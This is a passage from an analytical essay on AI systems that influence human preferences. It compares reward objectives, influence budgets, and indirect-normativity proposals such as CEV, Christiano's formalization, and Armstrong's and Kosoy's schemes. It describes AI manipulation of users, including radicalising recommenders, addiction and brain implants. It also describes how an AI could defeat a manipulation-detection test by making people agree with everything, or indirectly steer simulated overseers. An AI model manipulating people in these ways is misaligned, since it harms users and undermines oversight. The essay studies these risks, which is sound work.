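Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to make Derek a poet, but this is less obvious than their verdict on Bob. Derek said from the start that happiness wasn't the point, and many people would accept an unhappy life for the sake of good work. His case is more troubling if the AI motivates him with an electrode that produces wanting without liking, because he would then write all day under a compulsion, even though he had once asked for it.

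### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when preferences change. Several of them depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing. By their definition, an AI influences someone if that person's cognitive states unfold differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing, whether or not the AI intended this.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What influence it rewards | Where it fails |
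|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, judging that moment | Changes that make later moments score higher | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | Anything that leaves them approving | Influences Bob even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging everything | Whatever serves their first wants | Locks Bob in, and makes Derek a poet |
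| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Whatever those versions of them want | Still makes Derek a poet, and can't help people improve on the path they were on |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | None | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Influence that pays off at once | Keeps an influenced Bob influenced, and limits what the AI can do |
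| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Whatever that version wants, even if it changes the person into someone else | Someone has to select the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only influence that no version thinks worse than inaction | A single objecting version can block everything but inaction |

The formal condition behind ParetoUD is unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ meets it if

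$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that qualify, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. It never has to compare one version's points with another's.

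ParetoUD sometimes allows an AI to act. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade them to do either. Whichever job Taylor took, they would then prefer it to the other. But the future cook, the future teacher and the undecided Taylor all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may persuade Taylor either way. In the implant case, the present person objects, so the AI does nothing. It would also do nothing for a severely depressed patient who refuses treatment.

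Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcomes in the paper's examples, but mostly through inaction. The examples are toy problems with invented numbers, and Carroll and colleagues note that readers may disagree about which outcomes are bad. Still, a single counterexample can show that an objective isn't safe in every case.

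Privileged reward is a partial exception, since nothing is wrong with it if the designer selects a good version of the person. The doctors selected a version when they consulted their manic Parkinson's patient with the stimulator off. A designer could also select an idealised version that could never exist.

The list leaves out compromises between versions. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people making decisions about their own lives use a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. Suppose natural Bob's judgement has weight $w$ and influenced Bob's has weight $1-w$, with each judging every step. Influencing Bob then scores $100 - 200w$ per step and doing nothing scores $110w - 100$, so the AI leaves him alone only if $w$ is above about 0.65. With equal weights, it makes him a conspiracy theorist. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Carroll and colleagues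 warn that reassessing them at every decision could produce inconsistent plans.

Existing training methods resemble some of these objectives under simplifying assumptions. A recommender that learns from clicks over a long period is close to real-time reward, because people click according to what they want at that moment. Learning a reward model and then optimising it without updating it can resemble initial reward. Training a chatbot on raters' judgements of its answers resembles final reward, because raters judge each answer after reading it, when any flattery or persuasion in it has already affected them. If the assumptions fail, the learned reward is probably an unplanned mixture of many people's judgements at different moments.

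### What shorter planning horizons fix

Since Bob is safe from an AI that plans only two steps ahead, designers might try to solve the problem by shortening the horizon. This prevents some influence, because an AI that plans for a day can't learn a strategy that takes a month, and it has less time to make up for the reward it loses by making someone unhappy at first.

Limiting an AI to planning one step ahead doesn't prevent influence that works immediately. Such an AI will choose clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A longer horizon lets the AI take the lost trust into account, which was one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead. But a longer horizon could also reward the AI for getting users addicted, if addiction takes longer to develop.

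An AI can also have an incentive to influence people only at intermediate horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps. It then gains 9 points on the next step and one point fewer on each step after that, eventually falling below zero. Doing nothing gains 1 point per step. An AI maximising real-time reward chooses influence if its horizon is between 6 and 15 steps, and inaction if it is shorter or longer. A stimulator that people grew tolerant of could follow this pattern, with an unpleasant operation, a good period and then a decline. A designer who wanted to avoid this incentive would need to know how quickly tolerance develops.

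It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender chooses each video to maximise how long it predicts the user will keep watching in that session. It chooses one video at a time, but the watch time it predicts also depends on the videos that come later. Carroll and colleagues argue that if engineers keep retraining it on its own results and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually behave like a system that plans for the whole session.

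A one-step horizon rules out the implant if the person dislikes the operation and the AI judges only that step. It would fail if the implant were painless and felt wonderful within a second. It would also rule out the treatment for depression and almost anything else whose benefits take time.

### The same numbers with a different story

Bob's four numbers could equally describe other cases. In one, an AI decides each day whether to switch on a patient's electrode; in another, whether to give a child a reading lesson. In both, the effect wears off if the AI stops.

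| Score | Electrode | Education |
|---|---|---|
| −100 from the earlier person if the AI acts | The patient dreads the stimulation | The child dreads the lesson |
| 10 from the earlier person if it does nothing | The patient is content without it | The child is content to play |
| 100 from the later person if the AI acts | The patient loves the stimulation | The child loves reading |
| −100 from the later person if it does nothing | The patient can't bear a day without the current | The child can't bear a day without a book |

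Many people would side with the earlier patient and the later child. If they are right, no rule based only on the states, scores and transitions can get both cases right, because these are identical in the two cases and the rule has to make the same choice in both. Carroll and colleagues make this argument using Bob's case and that of an AI personal trainer, which can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want a nudge until she is energised, and then she wishes the AI would always nudge her. Carroll and colleagues aren't certain that the nudge is right, because Diana may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

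One objection is that the description leaves out what matters, such as whether lessons teach the child something true. A designer could add this to the state and write a rule that uses it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but doubt that anyone could include every relevant fact or get people to express it as a reward. Writing separate rules for an electrode and a reading lesson is easy, but it is much harder to write them for a social media feed, where every choice of post nudges someone towards some hobby, holiday or political party.

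The formalism also has a gap here, because each reward function scores what the AI does but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Natural Bob can object to seeing conspiracy theories, but has no separate way to object to becoming someone who likes them. Many people's main objection to the implant would be of this second kind. A person might not mind the stimulation and still refuse to let a device determine what they care about.

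L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest testing whether a nudge is legitimate by asking whether the nudged person judges afterwards that they are better off. The implant passes this test, as does anything else that reliably produces approval. Pettigrew's stricter test requires the person to agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. This blocks the implant, but it also blocks the reluctant child's reading lessons, because the child dreads them beforehand. ParetoUD extends the stricter test to policies with many steps, so it is cautious because it gives the earlier person a veto, not just because of a technical flaw.

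### Limiting how far a system shifts someone

Kanwal and Tran think that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations, and that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences anyway. They propose that an AI should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, within limits on how it may change them.

Several of their limits would not stop the implant in the hard version of the case, where the person approves after calm reflection. One requires that the person not regret the outcome at the end of the period, and this person doesn't. Another limits conflict between someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, but the implant may have changed all of these together. A third requires the AI to avoid increasing factual errors that shape the person's preferences. This would probably protect Bob, since conspiracy theories are mostly false, and it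 would allow the reading lessons. It need not rule out the implant, though, because an electrode can change what someone wants without giving them false beliefs.

Most of the work therefore falls to the limit they call bounded influence. It compares the person's preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ with their preferences under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. At time $t$, the difference is

$$\Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

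where $d$ is a measure of distance and $\mathbb{E}[\theta_t]$ is the person's expected preference state. The AI may use a policy only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t; \pi, \pi_0) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t$$

$B$ is a budget for the total influence over the whole period, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest difference allowed at any one time.

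Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much someone wants stimulation, and under the baseline they would stay at 5. Let $\delta_{\max}$ be 10 and the budget $B$ be 200 over a year of weekly steps. (Kanwal and Tran don't set any values.) An implant that raises the person to 90 creates a difference of 85, which exceeds $\delta_{\max}$, so the AI can't use it. Persuasion that raises them to 15 and keeps them there uses 10 points of the budget per week, so the AI can continue it for 20 weeks.

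The formula counts a change against the budget every week it lasts, so a 3-point shift that lasts all year uses 156, while a 10-point shift that lasts five weeks uses 50. This makes sense for cravings but less sense for education, where the change is supposed to last.

Kanwal and Tran also intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline. If the baseline were 50 and the limit were 10, the person could swing from 40 to 60 in a week without exceeding the limit. Because the formula compares averages, an AI could also toss a coin and push the person to either 0 or 100. The average would still be 50, so the measured difference would be zero. Designers could fix both problems by limiting the change from one week to the next and comparing the full range of possible outcomes.

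Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that it might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor for an educational AI. A tutor is a sensible baseline for the child because we already think teaching children to read is legitimate. But someone who thought the implant was legitimate could choose a clinic that routinely fits it as the baseline, and the AI could then fit the implant without using any of its budget.

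Minimal intervention isn't neutral either. Without intervention, someone addicted to heroin would stay at 90 on a scale of wanting it. An AI that helped them down to 20 would far exceed the limit, while one that left them addicted would use none of it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence, and that intervention may then be necessary to preserve the person's agency.

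They leave open the choice of baseline, the size of the budget and the measure of distance, but argue that their framework at least makes designers state these choices. That is an advantage over a recommender whose designers never chose a baseline. Designers face the same choice of baseline when they pick a default policy to make a learning process uninfluenceable.

Letting the person choose the baseline doesn't settle which moment's preferences should count, because they would choose differently at different times. Before the operation, the implant patient would choose a baseline without the device, and the AI could not operate. A month afterwards, they would choose a baseline that includes it, and the limit would count removing the device as the AI's influence.

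## Modelling an idealised or untouched person

If the person's answer about the implant depends on when the AI asks, designers could have the AI consult a substitute for the person it finds. Researchers have suggested a wiser version of the person, a copy who reflects inside a simulation, a composite of what the person thinks now, and the person as they were before the AI began to run. For each suggestion, we still need to check whether the substitute would approve of the implant and whether the AI could influence the answer.

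Several of these suggestions follow a pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. Designers don't describe good outcomes themselves. They describe a process for deciding what is good, and the AI acts on the result. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a typical definition, in which the utility of a world $w$ is

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection}$$

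This does not specify what reflection may involve. Reflection includes reading about the implant for a year, and might also include wearing one for a year.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

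Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to all of humanity and to everything people want. The AI starts from what it knows of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain. It works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. The AI acts on these wishes where they agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky intends this only as a starting point. The AI's main task is to find out what kind of system people would want in its place, and it might then rewrite itself or shut down.

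Knowing more would correct a mistaken belief about the implant, such as that the surgery is painful. Thinking faster might reveal a way to be happier without an electrode. The wish to be a better person matters most for cravings. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. An AI could leave out a craving for the next pulse on the same grounds, which deals with the easy version of the device case.

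In the hard version, the implanted person has no idealised self who would reject the device. CEV also takes predictable regret into account, and Yudkowsky writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now". But this person will not regret the device, so the only objection comes from the person before the operation.

Yudkowsky lets people decide which of their desires should count. The AI checks whether a person wants a desire included in their volition before it works out what that volition implies. The present person could use this to exclude every future self who has had stimulation, but a stimulated self with the same power would presumably include them again. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting rules might lead to different end points, each acceptable by its own standards, though he also thinks they might all converge.

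He proposes three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's volition is.
- **Muddle** is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present person.

None of these measures detects the implant. The AI can predict both answers, so there is little spread. The person is content with the device if they have it and without it if they don't, the reverse of the banana case. Distance ranges from wishes the person would accept at once to wishes they couldn't understand, but the implant patient understands their future self's approval and still rejects it.

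Yudkowsky at first wanted a further rule, that the AI should need much stronger agreement to do something than to refrain from it. If our remote descendants might value cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, that is a reason to stop people destroying cheesecake, but not to fill everyone's life with it. This rule would have helped here, because it would make a stimulated self's approval a weak reason to operate. But later in the same essay, Yudkowsky decides that such rules may not belong in the initial design, because compromises built in at the start may be impossible to vote out later.

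Operating on someone doesn't change a readout the AI has already taken of their brain. But the AI's conclusions shape the future it checks for regret. If it expects to fit the implant, it foresees a contented person with no regrets, which supports fitting it. Expecting to leave the person alone is self-confirming in the same way, because the AI then foresees a different contented person. Yudkowsky mentions a general problem of this kind, about the order in which the AI should evaluate things when its own output affects the future, and writes that he is still working on it.

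CEV also needs people's values to converge as they reflect. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* lists as a separate hypothesis that a person's values would converge on some utility function, given suitable time and resources. The implant makes it doubtful that there is only one such function, because the same person could reflect calmly with or without a history of stimulation and reach a stable view either way.

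### A simulated person who works out the goal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Paul Christiano, who later led the work on learning from pairs of clips, turned indirect normativity into a definition precise enough for a computer. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not claim to have solved the control problem.

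The definition has two parts. $H$ is a mathematical description of one person's brain, found by a brute-force search for a model that explains recordings of that brain. $T$ is an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The simulated person can use $T$ for as long as they like to work out what the AI should do. Eventually the process outputs a number, which the real AI tries to maximise. In the discussion of his summary, *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano explains that the simulated people could watch the AI reasoning about them when deciding what reward to give it, so the number can depend on how the AI behaves.

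The AI only has to reason about the result of this enormous calculation, without running it, much as a mathematician can prove things about a sum too long to add up.

If the recordings come from before the operation, the simulated person starts out opposed to the implant, but nothing about their surroundings keeps them opposed. A commenter pointed out that someone with complete control of their environment and unlimited computing power could easily wirehead themselves, perhaps starting by creating an attractive companion. A person alone with $T$ could do to themselves everything that designers fear the AI might do to them. They would also have nobody to ask for help, whereas the woman with the thalamic stimulator could beg other people to take it away.

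The same commenter compared the arrangement to kidnapping someone and locking them in a box until they answer a moral question, and said that after ten years they might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person would probably begin by making their surroundings very pleasant and creating a community to work with. He also raised the problem that someone who realises they exist only in a hypothetical situation may change their mind about how much people in hypothetical situations matter. Another participant suggested that if people's real values are largely selfish, the simulated people might instruct the AI to serve them instead of us.

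The AI's influence on the simulated person depends on how well the simulation is isolated. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), written a few months before the proposal, considers what happens when someone tries to specify a person whose environment another agent can alter. That agent can control the result without the person realising. In the 2012 version, the AI cannot change anything inside the simulation, because the simulated world is a mathematical object.

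The AI could still influence the simulated people indirectly, without sending them a message. They may try to predict the AI in order to control it, and it could then adopt a way of behaving that, once predicted, leads them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve. One reply was that the initial program should take no input from the AI and should not run a copy of it. Christiano only partly agreed, because he expected the simulated people to let the AI in once they were powerful enough to do so safely. Whether the AI can corrupt the answer then depends on how careful they are.

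The AI may also fail to understand the definition. Suppose designers replace the brain recordings with a scrambled code that no feasible computer can reverse, though the unlimited $T$ could. The definition still picks out the same person and goal, but the AI can no longer work out from it that this person would oppose torture, let alone brain implants. Christiano answered that the AI could borrow the models people already use to understand one another, or ask people. Asking about the implant would bring back the original problem, since the AI would again depend on answers from people it can change.

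Christiano later defined utility instead through questions about the future that an AI should find easier to answer. He acknowledged that the earlier version relied on hypothetical people so unlike real ones that they might reach bad conclusions.

### Assembling a goal from present thoughts

Armstrong's plan stays closer to the person as they are. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the plan as starting from partial preferences, which are judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using. The AI sorts these by level, with preferences about the world at the bottom and preferences about preferences above them. It then combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, and ends with a utility function over whole histories of the world.

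The AI builds this function for a short period around a single moment. Nobody has views on everything at one moment, so Armstrong fills the gaps with "one-step hypotheticals", brief questions that the person could answer without a long explanation that might sway them. Asking whether they would want an electrode that kept them happy whatever happened would probably qualify, but simulating a month of stimulation would not. Armstrong also restricts conditional preferences, such as wanting to adopt any view that a convincing argument supports. The AI may count such a preference only where a short, unmanipulative argument would be enough.

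To see how the combination works, suppose that someone's wish to feel happier counts 6 in favour of the implant, fear of surgery counts 2 against it, and fear of losing interest in their friends counts 3 against it. (The numbers are only illustrative.) The total is

$$6 - 2 - 3 = 1$$

so the AI would operate. Now add a preference about preferences, that happiness should come from things the person has actually done. If this halves the weight of happiness from an electrode, the total becomes

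$$3 - 2 - 3 = -2$$

and the AI leaves the person alone. Any reduction of more than a sixth would reverse the answer.

This lets the present person object directly to becoming someone who loves the device, which Carroll and colleagues' reward functions did not allow. But the result depends on how the AI measures the strength of each preference, and Armstrong hopes researchers will eventually be able to identify these preferences inside the brain. He also wants to give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply, and to slightly penalise ambiguous ones. If the implant counts as extreme, its appeal and the person's objection both shrink, and the slight penalty could determine the outcome.

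The AI would gain nothing by changing the person later, since the utility function comes from an earlier moment. The choice of moment matters a great deal, as it does when judging by initial preferences. Armstrong notes that a very short period may capture passing urges, while a longer one leaves more room for manipulation or drift. The method also removes mistaken beliefs but not bad values, so a cruel person's utility function would still be cruel.

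Armstrong expects many people to reject the resulting function, even if it is a good one, and insist that no machine will tell them what they want. He suggests that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. A commenter asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change their minds, and warned that they would trust it less if they found out about the manipulation. That worry seems right to me, because if an AI may adjust people until they agree with its account of them, their agreement can no longer be used to check that account. An AI with a mistaken account could use the same permission to make an implant patient content.

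### The user as an agent that came before the AI

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes that an AI take its goal from the user as they were before it ran. The AI searches its model of the world for agents that existed before it ran and could have prevented it from running. One of these is the user, whose goal the AI adopts. This doesn't require imagining a wiser person or simulating centuries of thought. The AI can't change a person in the past, so a change it makes now doesn't alter whose values it should serve.

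To infer the goal, Kosoy asks for which utility function $U$ the agent $A$ would count as highly intelligent. One way to measure this is

$$I(A,U) = -\log_2 P(\text{a random policy does at least as well as } A \text{ under } U)$$

Suppose only one random policy in 1,000 would avoid brain stimulation as reliably as the person does. The person then scores about 10 as an agent trying to avoid it, but close to 0 as an agent trying to obtain it, because almost any random policy would obtain it at least as well. Any behaviour scores highly under some contrived utility function, so the AI also has to favour simple ones.

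This measure avoids part of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because the exact opposite of a sensible account of someone's values now makes that person look hopelessly incompetent. It does this by assuming that people are good at getting what they value. If someone is already addicted when the AI starts running, that assumption repeats the mistake in the heroin model.

Modelling the person as they were before the AI started running excludes only that AI's influence. If a clinic fits the device on Monday and the AI starts running on Tuesday, the person being modelled is already stimulated. The AI could also choose an implant that the earlier person would have refused, if the goal it infers gives enough weight to pleasure. Past behaviour includes few choices about electrodes, so the AI would have to extend the person's goal to a situation they had never faced.

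### Judging the device from outside or from inside

A modelled human can judge the implant from outside, by learning about it without ever having it, or from inside, by undergoing stimulation first. Someone who undergoes a month of stimulation learns how it feels to live that way, but the experience may also change what they care about. Fred's diamond doesn't raise this issue, because opening box B gives him the missing fact without otherwise changing him.

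In the mid-1990s the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati made this kind of objection to "full information" theories of a person's good. According to these theories, what is good for you is roughly what you would want for yourself if you knew everything relevant about the lives you could lead. Some of that knowledge seems to require living those lives, since a written report may not convey what they are like. But someone who has lived them all may no longer be a suitable judge for the person who hasn't.

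Sobel considered different ways of giving the judge this experience. The judge might live each life in turn and remember the earlier ones. But some lives depend on not having had certain experiences, and nobody can learn what a sheltered life is like while remembering adventurous ones. With the implant, a person might find ordinary life flat after trying stimulation, or hardly notice what they had lost if they tried stimulation second. The alternative is to erase the judge's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end. Nobody knows how regaining so many memories at once would affect a person, or whether their verdict afterwards could be trusted.

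| How the AI asks | What the modelled human has learned | What could distort the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the implant to someone who has never had it | Facts, risks and other people's reports | Ignorance of how it feels, and the wording of the description |
| Asks while the current is on | How stimulation feels now | Craving and altered mood |
| Stops the current, waits and then asks | How it felt, and ordinary life afterwards | Withdrawal, and lasting changes from the stimulation |
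| Erases each period from memory, then restores both | Both ways of living, each without memories of the other | The restored memories themselves |

Rosati also argued that even if an informed version of me exists, we still need a reason why I should care what they want for me. Their character may differ from mine, and a person's character affects how a life seems to them. A shy person and an outgoing one can go to the same party and learn different things about it. So there may be no neutral position from which to appreciate every life and then compare them.

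In the implant case, this blocks the argument that the later self must be right because they have tried both options. That self does know more about stimulation, but is also a product of it. The manic Parkinson's patient who chose with his stimulator off was in the position described in the third row.

The AI may sometimes need to ask the simulated person after they have experienced the intervention. A severely depressed patient may refuse treatment because they cannot imagine being well, and experiencing the treatment could show them what that is like. But the treatment also changes the person who is judging it. Whether this is a worse problem than the patient's earlier ignorance depends on the intervention. An AI could at least keep the two answers separate. If it lets the simulated person undergo stimulation and then records a yes, it should not report this as the considered view of the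 person who refused.

### Whether an idealised person stays reliable

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophy of AI safety, doubts that humans are safe judges in unfamiliar conditions. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike their training data, and people may too. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, he pointed out that putting someone in simulated environments with false memories only moves this problem from the AI to the human. The risk is particularly high for an idealised human who lives for a thousand years with an unlimited computer, because no one has ever experienced those conditions.

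One reply is that an idealised human can be useful even if they are worse than a real one in most respects. They might be an inaccurate copy who stays sane for only an hour from some starting state. That is enough if designers use them only for that hour, in surroundings where they judge well and nobody is trying to influence them. Their work could lead to better copies, so the early errors need not affect the final result. Even on this view, they would still have real people's vulnerabilities if someone took them out of their safe surroundings.

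Suppose that a simulated person has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong in any hour. If they reflect continuously for 1,000 hours, the chance that they never go wrong is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

If designers restart them from the same healthy state every hour, about 990 of the 1,000 sessions should go well, as long as the errors are independent. Someone still has to combine the results. An AI that searches the sessions for the answer it ranks highest may well pick one of the ten bad ones, just as it can find a siren world.

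An hour is also too short to discover what months of stimulation would be like. The simulated person is reliable only within a narrow range, and staying within it means they can judge the implant only from the outside. Designers could give them records from people who had used it, but the simulated person would then be trusting those people's reports.

Wei Dai suggests that the AI first learn from the present person what conditions they want to live under while they work out their values. These might include a safe place to think, other people to talk to and some protection from strong outside pressure. The AI would then learn the person's full utility function only from possible future lives that meet these conditions. A person who opposes the implant could exclude every life that contains one, so their stimulated selves would not affect the utility function the AI learns.

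The essay's author objected that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want to reflect. Someone might ask for freedom from manipulation and yet do better if the AI argued with them about their values. Wei Dai agreed that he was almost certainly mistaken about some of this. He explained that he wants autonomy only because he doesn't know how to let an AI influence him safely. Excluding such influence could harm the depressed patient, who might rule out the lives in which treatment lets them think clearly.

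Even without drugs or electrodes, the values a person ends up with may depend on chance. Another participant imagined reading one philosopher before another and ending up with different goals. He still hoped that his eventual values would cluster around what he now considers most important, as long as no outside force pushed him elsewhere. If they do, reflection that starts from the present person is a fairly safe guide to most questions. The implant is worse than a change in reading order because it acts on the reward system that helps form those values.

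### Detecting manipulation by the effort it takes

All of these proposals need some way to tell reflection from interference. Counterfactual reward learning relies on what a person would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but Armstrong worried that it wasn't clear how to define this. He tried looking instead for signs that an AI had worked to produce a particular set of values, because an AI that turns a person into a devoted pursuer of some goal presumably has to steer them there with some precision.

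He looked for this steering by changing the AI's incentives slightly. Suppose the AI earns points for maximising either warmth or coolness, whichever the person agrees to want. Designers then add 10 points to its score if the person agrees to want warmth. If the AI can't influence the person, this bonus doesn't change what it does. If it can, the bonus gives it a reason to make them want warmth, and moving the bonus to coolness gives it a reason to make them want coolness instead. In an honest learning process, the person's final values should not depend sensitively on such adjustments.

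Armstrong then found a case that defeats the test. The AI might turn the person into a yes-man who agrees to whatever it proposes. This would suit an AI under a wide range of incentives, so the designers could move the bonus back and forth and find the same agreeable person every time. The implant could do this if stimulation made someone approve of everything, because the AI would then have no need to choose between warmth and coolness when it operates. Designers using the test would take the person's stability as a sign of honesty, when it came from the most thorough manipulation available.

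Even if effort is measured directly, a limit on it could forbid teaching a child to read and allow switching on an electrode that someone has already fitted. One measure is how small a fraction of the AI's possible actions would lead to the change in the person, on the view that a rarer result takes more optimisation. If one course of action in a million produces a fanatic for some obscure cause, that change takes about 20 bits of optimisation, since $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 20$. But teaching a child to read also takes a long and unusual series of actions, while switching on the electrode takes only one.

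The size of the effort also depends on where the count begins. Pressing the switch seems to take enormous optimisation if the count includes developing the electrode, finding the right place in the brain and persuading a surgeon, but very little if the device is already in place. Designers who already suspect a particular kind of manipulation could choose a starting point that exposes it, and the test for sensitivity to small bonuses might still catch an AI that steers people towards one specific goal. Neither method would be likely to catch an AI that found an easy way to make people agree with everything.
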